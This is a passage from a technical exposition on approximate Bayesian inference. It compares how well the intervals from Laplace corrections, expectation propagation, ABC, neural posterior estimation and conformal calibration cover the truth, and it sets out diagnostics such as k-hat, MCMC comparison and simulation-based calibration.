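The last row of the table uses a correction that van Niekerk and Rue (2024) proposed in *Low-rank Variational Bayes correction to the Laplace method*. They keep the Laplace precision matrix but replace the mode with the mean that minimises the KL divergence to the exact posterior. In the Poisson example, this moves the centre of the approximation for log λ from 1.386 to log 4 − 1/8 = 1.261, close to the exact posterior mean of 1.256. The standard deviation stays at 0.5, compared with the exact value of 0.533.

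The mode solves a linear system whose matrix is the Laplace precision. For large models, they adjust only a few entries on the right-hand side of this system, usually those for the fixed effects, instead of optimising every mean separately. Solving the adjusted system then updates all the other unknowns too.

They tested this on simulated low counts, where the Laplace method performs poorly. With 100 observations, the Laplace estimate of the intercept was −1.073 and the corrected one −1.199, while two MCMC samplers gave −1.196 and −1.180. With 20 observations, the samplers differed by 0.058, so that comparison is less precise, but the corrected estimate was closer to both than the Laplace estimate was.

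They also fitted a survival model with 39,158 unknowns to data on 1,043 leukaemia patients, correcting only four entries. The intercept matched that of a more elaborate Laplace method to three decimals, and the computation took 26 seconds instead of 1,276.

These comparisons mostly concern posterior means, and van Niekerk and Rue did not report how often the intervals contain the true values. They found that Laplace variances were often close to those from MCMC, but their correction does not fix the variance when it is wrong.

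### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation (EP), which Thomas Minka described in 2001, approximates the posterior one factor at a time. The exact posterior is proportional to the prior times a likelihood factor for each observation. EP replaces each likelihood factor with a simpler function, usually one with a normal shape, and the approximation q is the prior times these functions. It then repeats four steps for each factor until q stops changing.

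1. Divide q by the factor's current substitute.
2. Multiply the result by the exact factor.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of this distribution, and make the new q the normal distribution with the same mean and variance.
4. Divide the new q by the distribution from step 1 to get the factor's new substitute.

EP differs from VI mainly in step 3. Matching the mean and variance minimises the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so the average is over the more exact distribution. That average is intractable for the whole posterior, but EP needs it for only one factor at a time, often as a one-dimensional integral.

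EP therefore matches variances, whereas mean-field VI matches precisions. In the running example, one factor links θ1 and θ2, and EP with independent normals gives each parameter its exact variance of 1. This is the fit that minimises KL(p, q), so the intervals for the sum and the difference are still wrong.

EP matches moments one factor at a time, so its variances may be wrong for the full posterior. For example, three parameters might each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, with a separate factor in the posterior for each pair. EP with independent normals then gives each parameter a variance of 0.46, and its 95% intervals have 82% coverage. Mean-field VI gives a variance of 0.15 and 55% coverage.

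EP can also avoid the extra overconfidence that VI shows in mixture models. In the equal mixture of N(θ, 1) and N(−θ, 1), each likelihood factor sums over the two labels. In large samples, once q is narrow and close to the true θ, step 3 adds roughly the curvature of that factor to the precision. At θ = 1 these curvatures average 0.734, so EP's variance approaches the exact value, 1.36/n, and its interval reaches 95% coverage, compared with 91% for VI.

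When the posterior has two peaks, EP tends to cover both and VI only one. If the posterior is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), a normal with the same mean and variance gives a 95% interval of ±6.2, which contains 99.9% of the posterior probability and includes the nearly empty region between the peaks. The best normal under VI covers one peak, and its 95% interval contains about 48%.

In the Poisson example, matching the mean and variance of log λ gives an interval for the rate of 1.24 to 9.98, which contains 95.3% of the posterior. However, EP may never converge, and a substitute can end up with a negative variance. EP also has no simple equivalent of the ELBO that rises at every update.

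### Approximate Bayesian computation

The methods described so far need a formula for the likelihood. Many scientific models are simulators, programs that generate artificial data from chosen parameter values but don't provide that formula. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) needs only the simulator. In its simplest form, it draws θ from the prior, simulates data, and keeps θ if the simulated data fall within a tolerance ε of the observed data.

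The values it keeps are exact draws from the posterior given only that the data fell within ε of the observation, which is vaguer information than the observation itself. The one-observation example with prior N(0, 1), data from N(θ, 1) and y = 3 shows the effect.

| Tolerance ε | Draws kept | 95% interval | Width | Exact posterior probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | none | 0.11 to 2.89 | 2.77 | 95% |
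| 1 | 8% | −0.16 to 2.76 | 2.92 | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | −1.00 to 2.24 | 3.24 | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | −1.96 to 1.96 | 3.92 | 74% |

A loose tolerance widens the interval because it mixes the posteriors for many different data sets. With no limit on the tolerance, ABC returns the prior. A loose tolerance also pulls the centre of the interval towards the prior mean, so the interval for ε = 3 is 17% wider than the exact one but contains less of the exact posterior.

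Tightening the tolerance removes both errors but rejects more draws. At ε = 0.1, only 0.6% are accepted, even with a single number as data. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-Based Inference* that a good distance also becomes harder to define as the data gain dimensions. Analysts often compare summary statistics instead of the full data, which loses information unless the summaries are sufficient.

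Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of failure in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* They ran basic ABC on several benchmark simulators, comparing the full data and keeping the closest 1% of draws, or 100 draws if that was more. On some problems the credible regions covered the truth less often than stated. They suggest that the tolerance lets probability shift to the wrong place and that a small number of draws makes the region inaccurate. A wide ABC interval may therefore still cover the truth less often than stated.

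### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) also uses only simulations, but it doesn't discard most of them. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a data set for each draw, and trains a neural network to turn a data set x into a distribution q(θ | x). Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. The trained network then returns an approximate posterior for any new data set almost instantly, a property called amortisation.

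Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of a thrown ball. The task is to infer the throwing angle from the distance, which also depends on the wind. A ball that lands 13 metres away could have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, so the posterior has two peaks. A network that outputs a single normal distribution would have to span both peaks. They used a normalizing flow, a network that can represent more complicated shapes, and trained it on 1,000 simulated throws.

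Up to a constant, the training loss for neural posterior estimation (NPE) is the KL divergence KL(p, q), averaged over data sets, where p is the exact posterior and q is the approximation. This loss penalises q for missing regions where p has probability, so NPE has no built-in tendency to produce posteriors that are too narrow. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, it would recover the exact posterior.

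A finite training set can make a neural posterior estimator's credible intervals too narrow. Suppose a network predicts the posterior mean as a weighted sum of 200 normally distributed features of the data, and estimates its variance from its errors on 1,000 training pairs. The weights partly fit the noise, so the estimated variance is about 0.8 times the correct one, while errors on new data sets have a variance about 1.25 times the correct one. The 95% interval then contains the truth about 88% of the time. With 100,000 pairs, coverage returns to 95%.

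### What Hermans and colleagues found

Hermans and colleagues tested NPE, two versions of ABC and several related neural methods on seven simulators, ranging from a toy problem to gravitational waves. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and measured prior-averaged coverage. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with fewer simulations, but using many did not guarantee good coverage.

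Sequential methods, which concentrate new simulations around the current estimate of one posterior, did worse than amortised ones. If an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds rarely simulate them, and the error can grow. Sequential methods are also hard to check. Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure for 300 data sets on each problem. This took an average of about 2,800 days of processor time per sequential method, compared with 200 per amortised method.

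Averaging the posteriors from five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but the average could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the simulations was less reliable, perhaps because each resample contains fewer distinct examples.

### Where neural estimators stand in 2025 and 2026

Neural estimators now do well on small problems. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary NPE on four of the same simulators, with up to 65,536 simulations, and found it nearly calibrated. Two training methods designed to improve coverage made little difference. One of them, which penalises only undercoverage, was the furthest from the correct value on an independent calibration score in 10 of 12 settings.

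Applied work gives similar results. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports an estimator that passed two calibration tests with a barely visible trend towards overconfidence. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a neural estimator had good coverage for the distances over which people sense each other, but was slightly overconfident about another set of parameters. One network can therefore give reliable intervals for some parameters but not others.

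Overconfidence persists when the unknown is an image. Remy and colleagues trained diffusion models to reconstruct images from indirect measurements such as MRI scans. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on a measure that equals 0.667 for a calibrated model and less for an overconfident one. Further ordinary training didn't help.

Adding a penalty for poor coverage brought the score close to the calibrated value on all three imaging problems and widened the posteriors by 15% to 58%. But on one problem, coverage still differed from the nominal level by an average of 28 percentage points. On the MRI problem, the improvement disappeared when the researchers generated images in 100 or 500 steps instead of the 20 they used in training.

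Other methods are designed to err towards intervals that are too wide. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes balancing, an extra training term that usually produces posteriors that are calibrated or too wide. It also proposes Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty about the network's own weights and can work with few simulations. Delaunoy accepts the extra width because an interval that is too narrow can rule out a true theory, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out a false one.

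Correcting an estimator can make its intervals too wide, which makes them less informative. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) recalibrated a related type of estimator for two cosmological parameters. In one region of the parameter space, the estimator's intervals for w went from almost perfect to far too wide, and its estimates were no more accurate.

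### Conformal calibration

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) offers a correction with a mathematical guarantee. The correction builds on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose how large a region must be.

1. Simulate new pairs of parameters and data from the prior and the model, 999 for example.
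2. Give each pair the score 1/q(θ | x), which is large when the approximation considers the true θ unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off for a 95% region.
4. For the real data, keep every θ whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The new pair and the 999 old ones come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The region therefore contains the truth with probability between 95% and 95.1%, however bad q is. This is prior-averaged coverage, which also averages over the data and the calibration pairs, so it does not guarantee coverage for a fixed true value or a particular data set.

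On a set of standard benchmark simulators, Patel and colleagues found that calibrated NPE regions had almost exactly the nominal coverage. They then compared three training objectives on two further problems, a time series model with changing volatility and two unknowns, and a simulator of galaxy spectra with eleven unknowns. The objectives were the ELBO, a tighter version of it called the importance-weighted bound, and the forward objective that NPE uses. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% regions before calibration.

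| Training objective | Volatility model | Galaxy spectra |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 4% | 68% |
| Importance-weighted bound | 41% | 92% |
| Forward objective | 93% | 95% |

After calibration, all six figures were about 95%, but the regions differed greatly in size. For the volatility model, the forward objective's regions were a little over half the size of the ELBO's. For the galaxy spectra, Patel and colleagues judged the corrected regions from the ELBO and the importance-weighted bound too large to be informative. Conformal calibration corrects a bad approximation's average coverage, but it can't make the regions informative. Their full procedure, CANVI, therefore compares several approximations, picks the one with the smallest regions, and calibrates it again on fresh simulations to preserve the coverage guarantee.

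### Coverage for the data actually observed

The one-observation example shows how weak a guarantee of average coverage can be. Suppose q is a normal distribution centred on y instead of y/2, with a fixed but wrong variance. Conformal calibration gives y ± 1.96 whatever that variance is, because the errors y − θ are standard normal. This ordinary confidence interval has the right coverage on average, but when y = 3 it contains only 74% of the exact posterior probability.

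Under this scoring rule, the regions can differ from the exact credible regions even when q is the exact posterior, because the method uses one density cut-off for all data sets. Patel and colleagues state that the regions are then exact, which is true if the posterior has the same shape and width for every data set, but not in general. If half of all data sets give a normal posterior with standard deviation 1 and half give one with standard deviation 3, the calibrated 95% regions contain 98% of the probability in each narrow posterior and 92% in each wide one.

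Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) present two methods in *CP4SBI* for calibrating credible regions from an approximate posterior q(θ | x). One uses a regression tree to group simulated data sets with similar scores, and calculates a separate cut-off for each group. The other replaces each score with its rank among the scores of draws from q(θ | x), which puts narrow and wide posteriors on the same scale. If q were the exact posterior, the second method would give correct coverage for every data set, up to simulation error.

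They tested both on ten benchmarks with available draws from the exact posterior, using 10,000 simulations in total and a nominal level of 90%. For NPE, their methods came closer to 90% coverage for individual data sets on eight of the ten benchmarks. On a predator-prey model, a single cut-off for all data sets did better. With only 2,000 simulations, the tree method did no better than a single cut-off, probably because each group had too few examples.

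The guarantee for each group of data sets holds at any sample size, but coverage for an individual data set is correct only in the limit of many simulations. The group guarantee requires separate simulations for building the groups and for setting their cut-offs. Cabezas and colleagues used the same simulations for both and report that this made little difference to average coverage.

All of this assumes that the simulator and the prior are right. The calibration pairs come from the same simulator and prior as the training pairs, so calibration tests cannot reveal an error in either. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) makes this point about the simulator.

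## Checking a single fit for failure

Even when the model is right, a variational interval can be wrong for three reasons. The optimiser may have stopped before finding the best member of the variational family, the family may be too simple for the posterior, or the posterior may have several modes (separate peaks) of which the fit covers only one. The ELBO can level off in all three cases. An analyst with one data set can run the following checks, listed roughly from least to most computation.

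| Check | Extra work | Cause it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratios (k-hat) | A few thousand density evaluations | Any of the three, without showing which | Modes far from the fit, intervals that are too wide |
| Longer runs from different starts | Several more fits | Early stopping, several modes | Modes that no run reaches |
| Full-rank refit | One slower fit | Correlations that the mean-field family left out | Skewed posteriors, several modes |
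| Error bounds | One more fit, with a different objective | Errors in means and standard deviations | Modes far from the fit |
| MCMC on a subset or a smaller model | Minutes to hours | Any of the three, in the reduced problem | Errors that depend on the size of the problem |
| MCMC on the full model | Often hours or more | Any of the three | Modes that the sampler does not reach |

### Importance ratios and k-hat

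An importance ratio is the posterior density at a point divided by the density of q there. Prior times likelihood, p(θ, y), can replace the posterior density because the two differ only by a constant factor. If q matches the posterior, all the ratios are equal. If q is too narrow, a few draws from its tails have ratios far larger than the rest.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, turned this into a diagnostic, k-hat, in four steps.

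1. Draw S values θ_s from q, for example 4,000.
2. Compute the ratio r_s = p(θ_s, y) / q(θ_s) for each draw.
3. Keep the largest ratios, either S/5 or 3√S of them, whichever is fewer. With 4,000 draws this is 190.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to these ratios. Its estimated shape parameter is k-hat.

A larger shape k means a heavier tail. The average of r^α is finite only for powers α below 1/k, so the ratios have infinite variance if k is above 0.5.

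In the running example, k is exactly ρ, because the average of r^α under the mean-field fit is finite only if α is below 1/ρ. For any mean-field fit to a normal posterior, k equals one minus the uncertainty quantification fraction of Goplerud and colleagues, so k depends on the worst interval the fit could give for any weighted sum of the parameters. An estimate of k from a finite number of draws will differ somewhat from the exact value.

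Yao and colleagues judged a fit close enough to the posterior if k-hat was below 0.5, imperfect but usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. In 2024, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, replaced these fixed thresholds with the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log10(S), where S is the number of draws. k-hat should be below 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. The documentation for the R package loo, *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, gives the same rule.

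These thresholds show whether importance sampling can repair the fit. Importance sampling weights each draw from q by its ratio, and the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the weighted draws become the ends of a new interval. Pareto smoothing replaces the largest ratios with values from the fitted tail, which makes the result less erratic. Vehtari and colleagues estimate that the smoothed method needs about 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 2,200 at k = 0.7 and ten billion at k = 0.9.

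The original interval can be wrong even when k-hat is below the threshold. At ρ = 0.5, k is 0.5, yet the mean-field intervals cover 91% for each parameter and 83% for the sum. At ρ = 0.7, they cover 84% and 72%. An analyst with an acceptable k-hat should therefore report the reweighted interval. When Vehtari and colleagues tested a density estimate with 400 unknowns, a normal-based approximation with reweighting took 1.3 seconds, while MCMC took half an hour. The mean k-hat was 0.55 with 10,000 draws, and the reweighted estimate was close to the MCMC one.

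### When k-hat disagrees with the interval

The interval for a single parameter can be good even when k-hat is high. In the earlier example with 100 parameters and pairwise correlations of 0.1, k is 0.92 because the approximation greatly understates the variance of the parameters' sum, but the interval for each parameter is nearly right.

The same thing happens when only the shape of the joint distribution is slightly wrong. Vehtari and colleagues approximated a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution that matched its variance for every parameter. In one dimension, 10,000 draws were ample, but in 128 dimensions only a few had weights noticeably above zero. In an applied example, *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) reports that errors in estimated distances to supernovae did not appear to correlate with k-hat.

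Computing k-hat separately for each parameter does not solve this, because it needs the exact marginal density, which is usually unknown. Yao and colleagues also point out that the per-parameter k-hat can be misleadingly small when the marginal fit is too wide, because a wide q keeps the ratios bounded. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, independent normals with variance 1.9 would give bounded ratios and an excellent k-hat, but their intervals would be 38% too wide for each parameter and more than four times the correct width for the difference.

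A missed mode is a more serious failure, because k-hat can still indicate a perfect fit. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in another at 3. A normal q converges to one of the peaks, where the ratio of posterior to q is constant, so k is 0. The 95% interval contains 76% of the posterior probability if q converged to the larger peak, and 19% if it converged to the smaller one. Any diagnostic that uses only draws from q can miss a mode in the same way.

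Good predictions can't replace k-hat as a check on a fit. Yao and colleagues fitted logistic regressions whose predictors had correlations from 0 to 0.99. As the correlation rose, the mean-field fit generally got worse, but its predictions for new data improved because prediction became easier.

### Did the optimiser stop too early?

When k-hat is high, the optimiser is the first thing to check, because a longer run often fixes the problem. Yao and colleagues ran mean-field ADVI on a linear regression with 10,000 observations and 100 coefficients. K-hat was 4.4 with the default tolerance, which ends the run when the relative change in the ELBO falls below 1%, and 0.61 with a tolerance of 0.001%.

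A relative tolerance of 1% is loose because the ELBO usually grows in magnitude with the amount of data. If the ELBO is −10,000, this tolerance allows changes of up to 100. Moving the centre of a normal fit by one posterior standard deviation lowers the ELBO by only 0.5, but reduces the posterior probability inside the 95% interval to 83%.

With a tighter tolerance, the stopping rule may never end the run, because ADVI's random draws keep its ELBO estimates fluctuating. *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2020) reports a regression with 13 coefficients that stopped too early, after 2,100 steps with a k-hat of 0.90, and a hierarchical model of radon levels that had not stopped after 15,000. DADVI, a related method, avoids the fluctuation by using the same random draws throughout.

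Near the optimum, the noise also keeps the fitted means and covariances moving around their best values, and their total error grows with the number of values being fitted. A full-rank fit in many dimensions can therefore be poor even when its family contains the exact posterior. Dhaka and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the fitted values over the later steps of the run. In the regression with 13 coefficients, running for 5,900 steps and averaging lowered k-hat to 0.06. Averaging after the early stop raised it to 11.2, because the average included steps taken far from the optimum.

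They used the R-hat diagnostic from MCMC to decide when averaging can start. R-hat compares the variation between several runs with the variation within each, and is close to 1 when the runs agree. They required a value below 1.1 over the last 100 steps. Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust, Automated, and Accurate Black-box Variational Inference*, found that 100 steps are too few for hard problems and made the number of steps adapt to the problem. In their comparison, the usual ELBO rule sometimes stopped too early or too late, while the adaptive R-hat rule consistently stopped after convergence.

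Running the same fit from several widely spread starting points distinguishes early stopping from multiple modes. If the runs move closer together as they continue, the optimiser had not finished. If each settles at a different solution, the ELBO has several local maxima, often because the posterior has several modes. Dhaka and colleagues ran a small neural network four times and got a maximum R-hat of 4.8, a sign of multiple modes that they could not have seen from a single run.

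Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If each independent run is equally likely to end at either of two solutions, four runs all reach the same one with probability 1/8, and ten runs with probability 1/512. Runs that start close together may agree no matter how many there are.

### Several modes and mode collapse

Mode collapse means the fit covers one mode of the posterior and misses the others. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, illustrate it with two parameters whose posterior is an equal mixture of two normals centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m), each with variances of 1 and no correlation. At m = 3, the mean-field fit covers only one component, and the starting point determines which.

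The cause is that q treats θ1 and θ2 as independent. If q gives each parameter an even chance of being positive or negative, it must place half its probability where the signs differ, and the posterior has almost none there. At m = 3, independent factors that match both marginal distributions exactly have a KL divergence of about 6.6, while a q that covers only one component has a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69.

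Sheng and colleagues prove when this must happen. They call two components ε-separated if there are two different parameters, and a cut-off for each, such that the following holds. One component has probability at least 1 − ε of lying on one side of both cut-offs, and the other has probability at least 1 − ε of lying on the opposite side of both. Let b be log 2 plus the smallest KL divergence that any independent q can reach. If ε is at most e^(−2b), every optimal mean-field fit gives one of the two regions a probability of at most

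½ (1 − t − √(1 − 2t)), where t = b / log(1/ε)

In the example, b is at most 2 log 2 because a fit to one component has a divergence of at most log 2. With both cut-offs at zero, ε is 0.0027 at m = 3, and the neglected region has probability at most 1.8% under q. At m = 2, ε is 0.045 and this bound rises to 11%. At m = 1, ε is 0.29, which is too large for the theorem to apply.

The theorem applies to factors of any shape but requires the components to be separated along two parameters. If they differ along only one, a factor with two peaks can cover both. ADVI's normal factors and a full-rank Gaussian have only one peak, so they cannot do this.

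Small changes in the data can also switch the fit from one mode to another. Sheng and colleagues show that when components don't overlap, the best fit jumps between them as the mixing weight crosses a critical value. This value is one half if the parameters are independent within each component, so q can give no probability to a component that has 49% of the posterior probability.

Mode collapse can happen even when the variational family can represent every mode. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies fitting one mixture of normals to another. During optimisation, the fitted components can move to the same place, or the weight of one can fall to zero. Restarts are therefore still necessary with a more flexible family.

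Collapse onto one mode can be harmless, for example when the modes differ only in how the clusters are labelled. Sheng and colleagues fitted a two-component mixture to the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, where the posterior has two such modes with equal probability. Mean-field VI covered only one mode in all five runs, but this would not make an interval for the average duration any worse. Their remedy, which also optimises a rotation of the parameters, covered both modes and gave the less heavily weighted one an average probability of 0.30.

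If the modes are different explanations of the data, the analyst needs to combine their fits. When each fit matches its own mode well, its ELBO is the log evidence plus the log of that mode's share of the posterior. In the example with peaks at 0 and 3, the two ELBOs differ by log 4, which gives weights of 80% and 20%. An interval from the weighted mixture of the fits then includes both peaks.

### Is the family too simple?

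If the runs agree but k-hat stays high, the variational family is the likely cause, and the natural next step is to refit with a full-rank Gaussian. In the running example, the mean-field interval is ±0.85 and the full-rank interval is ±1.96. If the full-rank interval is right, a mean-field interval 90% as wide contains 92% of the posterior probability, one 70% as wide contains 83%, and one half as wide contains 67%. The comparison should include any sums, differences or predictions the analyst plans to report.

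If the widths agree, the correlations do not matter for those quantities, but both fits may still be wrong in another way. Dhaka and colleagues fitted a full-rank Gaussian to the eight-schools model. In the model's usual form, the spread of the school effects depends strongly on the standard deviation between schools, which gives the posterior a funnel shape. No Gaussian has that shape, so k-hat was still 0.78 after a long run with averaging. Rewriting the model with standardised school effects reduced it to 0.63. Yao and colleagues found a similar change with mean-field ADVI, from 1.00 to 0.64. If k-hat stays high after a full-rank fit has converged, the analyst should rewrite the model or use MCMC.

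### Bounds on the errors in means and variances

*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) derives bounds on the errors themselves. It also shows that a small KL divergence does not bound these errors. For example, if the approximation q is a standard normal and the posterior p is a Student's t distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom, KL(q, p) is below 0.12, but the variance of p can be arbitrarily larger than that of q.

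They use the Wasserstein distance instead. In the version that matters here, it is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move the probability in q to turn it into p. If this distance is at most w, then no posterior mean or standard deviation is wrong by more than w. Nobody can compute the distance directly, but two quantities from variational fits lead to a bound on it. One is the ELBO. The other, the CUBO or χ upper bound, is never below the log evidence:

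CUBO(q) = ½ log E_q[(p(θ, y) / q(θ))²]

The calculation takes three steps.

1. Find a q that minimises the CUBO, and a second distribution, η, that maximises the ELBO.
2. Compute δ = 2 (CUBO(q) − ELBO(η)).
3. Compute w = C (e^δ − 1)^(1/4), where C is twice the fourth root of the average fourth power of the distance between a draw from q and its centre.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, w is 7.6 even when q consists of independent normals with exactly the right means and standard deviations. For the usual mean-field fit, the CUBO and the bound are infinite. In the rewritten eight-schools model, Huggins and colleagues obtained a bound of 15, while the actual errors were 0.14 for the means and 0.03 for the standard deviations.

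Even a tight bound on the errors in means and standard deviations does not limit the error in an interval's probability. Welandawe and colleagues note that the KL divergence does, because the two distributions' probabilities for any interval differ by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points requires a divergence of 0.0008 or less. An analyst can use δ in this formula because it is an upper bound on KL(p, q).

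Both quantities are estimated from random draws, so a missed mode can make the estimated bound far too small. Huggins and colleagues trust the CUBO estimate only if k-hat is at most 0.7, but a missed mode can make k-hat too small as well.

### Comparing with MCMC

The most direct check is to calculate the percentage of MCMC draws that fall inside the variational interval. If 61% of the draws lie inside a nominal 95% interval, the interval contains about 61% of the exact posterior probability. This takes far fewer draws than computing an accurate interval from MCMC. With 400 independent draws, the percentage is accurate to within about 5 points. The sampler should also be checked for convergence, since it can take an extremely long time to move between separated modes.

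Checking a fit against MCMC can take much longer than the fit itself. When Yao and colleagues fitted a model with 7,129 gene measurements to 72 leukaemia samples, ADVI took a few minutes and MCMC took hours. The k-hat for the ADVI fit was 9.8, and ADVI had missed one of the two peaks in the posterior of some coefficients, so this model needed MCMC despite the extra time.

When MCMC on all the data takes too long, running it on a random subset may be enough to check the variational intervals. In an ordinary regression with a weak prior, the subset gives wider intervals, but the ratio of variational to exact width stays about the same. The analyst can therefore estimate the ratio from 1,000 rows and apply it to the fit on a million rows.

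Models with group effects need more care because this ratio depends on the number of observations per group. In the earlier example, coverage was 45% with ten observations per group and 15% with a hundred. Dropping whole groups preserves the ratio, but removing observations from every group would hide most of the problem.

Testing the approximation on a smaller model can also make it look more accurate than it is on the full one. With pairwise correlations of 0.1, the 95% mean-field interval for the sum of the parameters has 83% coverage with 10 parameters and 43% with 100. A failure on the small model makes the full fit suspect, but a pass is little evidence about quantities that combine many parameters.

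### One regression taken through the checks

Huggins and colleagues fitted a regression with two coefficients to 25 simulated observations whose errors had slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. They compared three approximations with the exact posterior. The mean-field families used t distributions with 40 degrees of freedom, which are nearly normal. The errors in the table combine both coefficients.

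| | Mean-field, best ELBO | Mean-field, best CUBO | Full-rank, best ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-hat | 0.92 | 0.34 | −0.93 |
| Divergence bound δ | 8.7 | 4.9 | 0.006 |
| Wasserstein bound w | 4.4 | 8.4 | 0.39 |
| Actual error in standard deviations | 0.73 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Same error after reweighting | 0.49 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Actual error in covariances | 0.92 | 0.72 | below 0.1 |

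An analyst would probably start with the mean-field fit in the first column, whose k-hat of 0.92 is a clear warning. Its means are within 0.01 of the exact ones, so early stopping is not the main problem. If the two coefficients have equal variances, the reported errors imply exact standard deviations of about 0.66, mean-field ones of about 0.14, and a posterior correlation near −0.97. The nominal 95% mean-field interval for each coefficient then contains only about a third of the exact posterior probability.

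The full-rank refit widens the intervals almost fivefold and lowers k-hat to −0.93. The bound w is not reassuring on its own, because it allows errors of up to 0.39 in a standard deviation of 0.66. The divergence bound is more useful. With δ = 0.006, √(δ/2) is 0.055, so each 95% interval must contain at least 89% of the exact posterior probability. The standard deviations are within 0.01 of those of the exact posterior.

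A good k-hat is not enough, as the middle column shows. Its k-hat of 0.34 passes every threshold, and the intervals for the individual coefficients are nearly right. But the fit leaves out the strong negative correlation between the coefficients, so its interval for their sum is several times too wide. Reweighting removes most of this error.

All these checks compare q with the posterior of the chosen model, so a fit can pass every one and still give intervals with poor coverage if the model is wrong. In the earlier regression, where the actual noise variance was three times the assumed one, a full-rank fit could have an excellent k-hat and match MCMC, yet its nominal 95% intervals would cover the true value only 74% of the time, as would those from the exact posterior.

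## Measuring coverage on simulated data

An analyst who simulates the data knows the true parameter value and can count how often an approximate interval contains it. This requires refitting the model to many simulated datasets but doesn't require the exact posterior, so it works for models where MCMC would take too long.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that a single simulated data set is not enough to check an algorithm. In the one-observation example, suppose the truth is 2 and the simulated y is 1. The exact 95% interval runs from −0.89 to 1.89 and misses the truth. If a coding error made both the prior variance and the noise variance ten times too large, the interval would run from −3.88 to 4.88 and contain the truth. Only the results over many data sets can show which code is right.

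### Simulation-based calibration

Talts and colleagues call their procedure simulation-based calibration (SBC). It has five steps.

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model at that value, with the same size and predictors as the real data.
3. Fit the approximation to the simulated data, with the same settings as in the real analysis, and take L draws from it.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value. This count is the truth's rank, between 0 and L.
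5. Repeat for N data sets and test whether the ranks are uniform.

If the fit is exact, the truth and the L draws come from the same distribution given the simulated data, so the truth is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 possible ranks. This also holds for any function of the parameters, such as a sum or a prediction, so an analyst can test the quantity they plan to report.

The ranks give the prior-averaged coverage of every central interval at once. With 199 draws, for example, the 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest draw to the 5th largest. The interval contains the truth when the rank is from 5 to 194, which covers 190 of the 200 possible ranks.

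Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an earlier version of this check in 2006 that used the proportion of draws below the truth and treated it as continuous. Talts and colleagues applied it to a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, and it wrongly indicated serious problems. This happened partly because a proportion from a finite number of draws can take only a few values, and partly because successive MCMC draws are correlated, which makes the truth fall near the ends of the ordering too often. Using ranks solves the first problem, and thinning (keeping only every k-th MCMC draw) largely solves the second. Draws from a variational fit are independent, so they need no thinning.

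### Reading the histogram

The shape of the rank histogram indicates what is wrong with the fit. The table shows the shares of ranks we would expect for normal posteriors. The intervals that are too narrow and too wide come from the running example at ρ = 0.9.

| Error in the fit | Shape | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 10% | 20% | 10% | 95% |
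| Too narrow (mean-field, θ1) | U | 29% | 9% | 29% | 61% |
| Too wide (mean-field, θ1 − θ2) | Hump | 4% | 27% | 4% | 99% |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | Slope | 22% | 18% | 4% | 92% |

The slope runs in the opposite direction to the bias because when the fitted values are too high, few draws lie below the truth, so low ranks are too common. The histogram is also more useful than the coverage figure alone. In the last row, it shows that the interval is in the wrong place, whereas 92% coverage looks like a small problem with the width.

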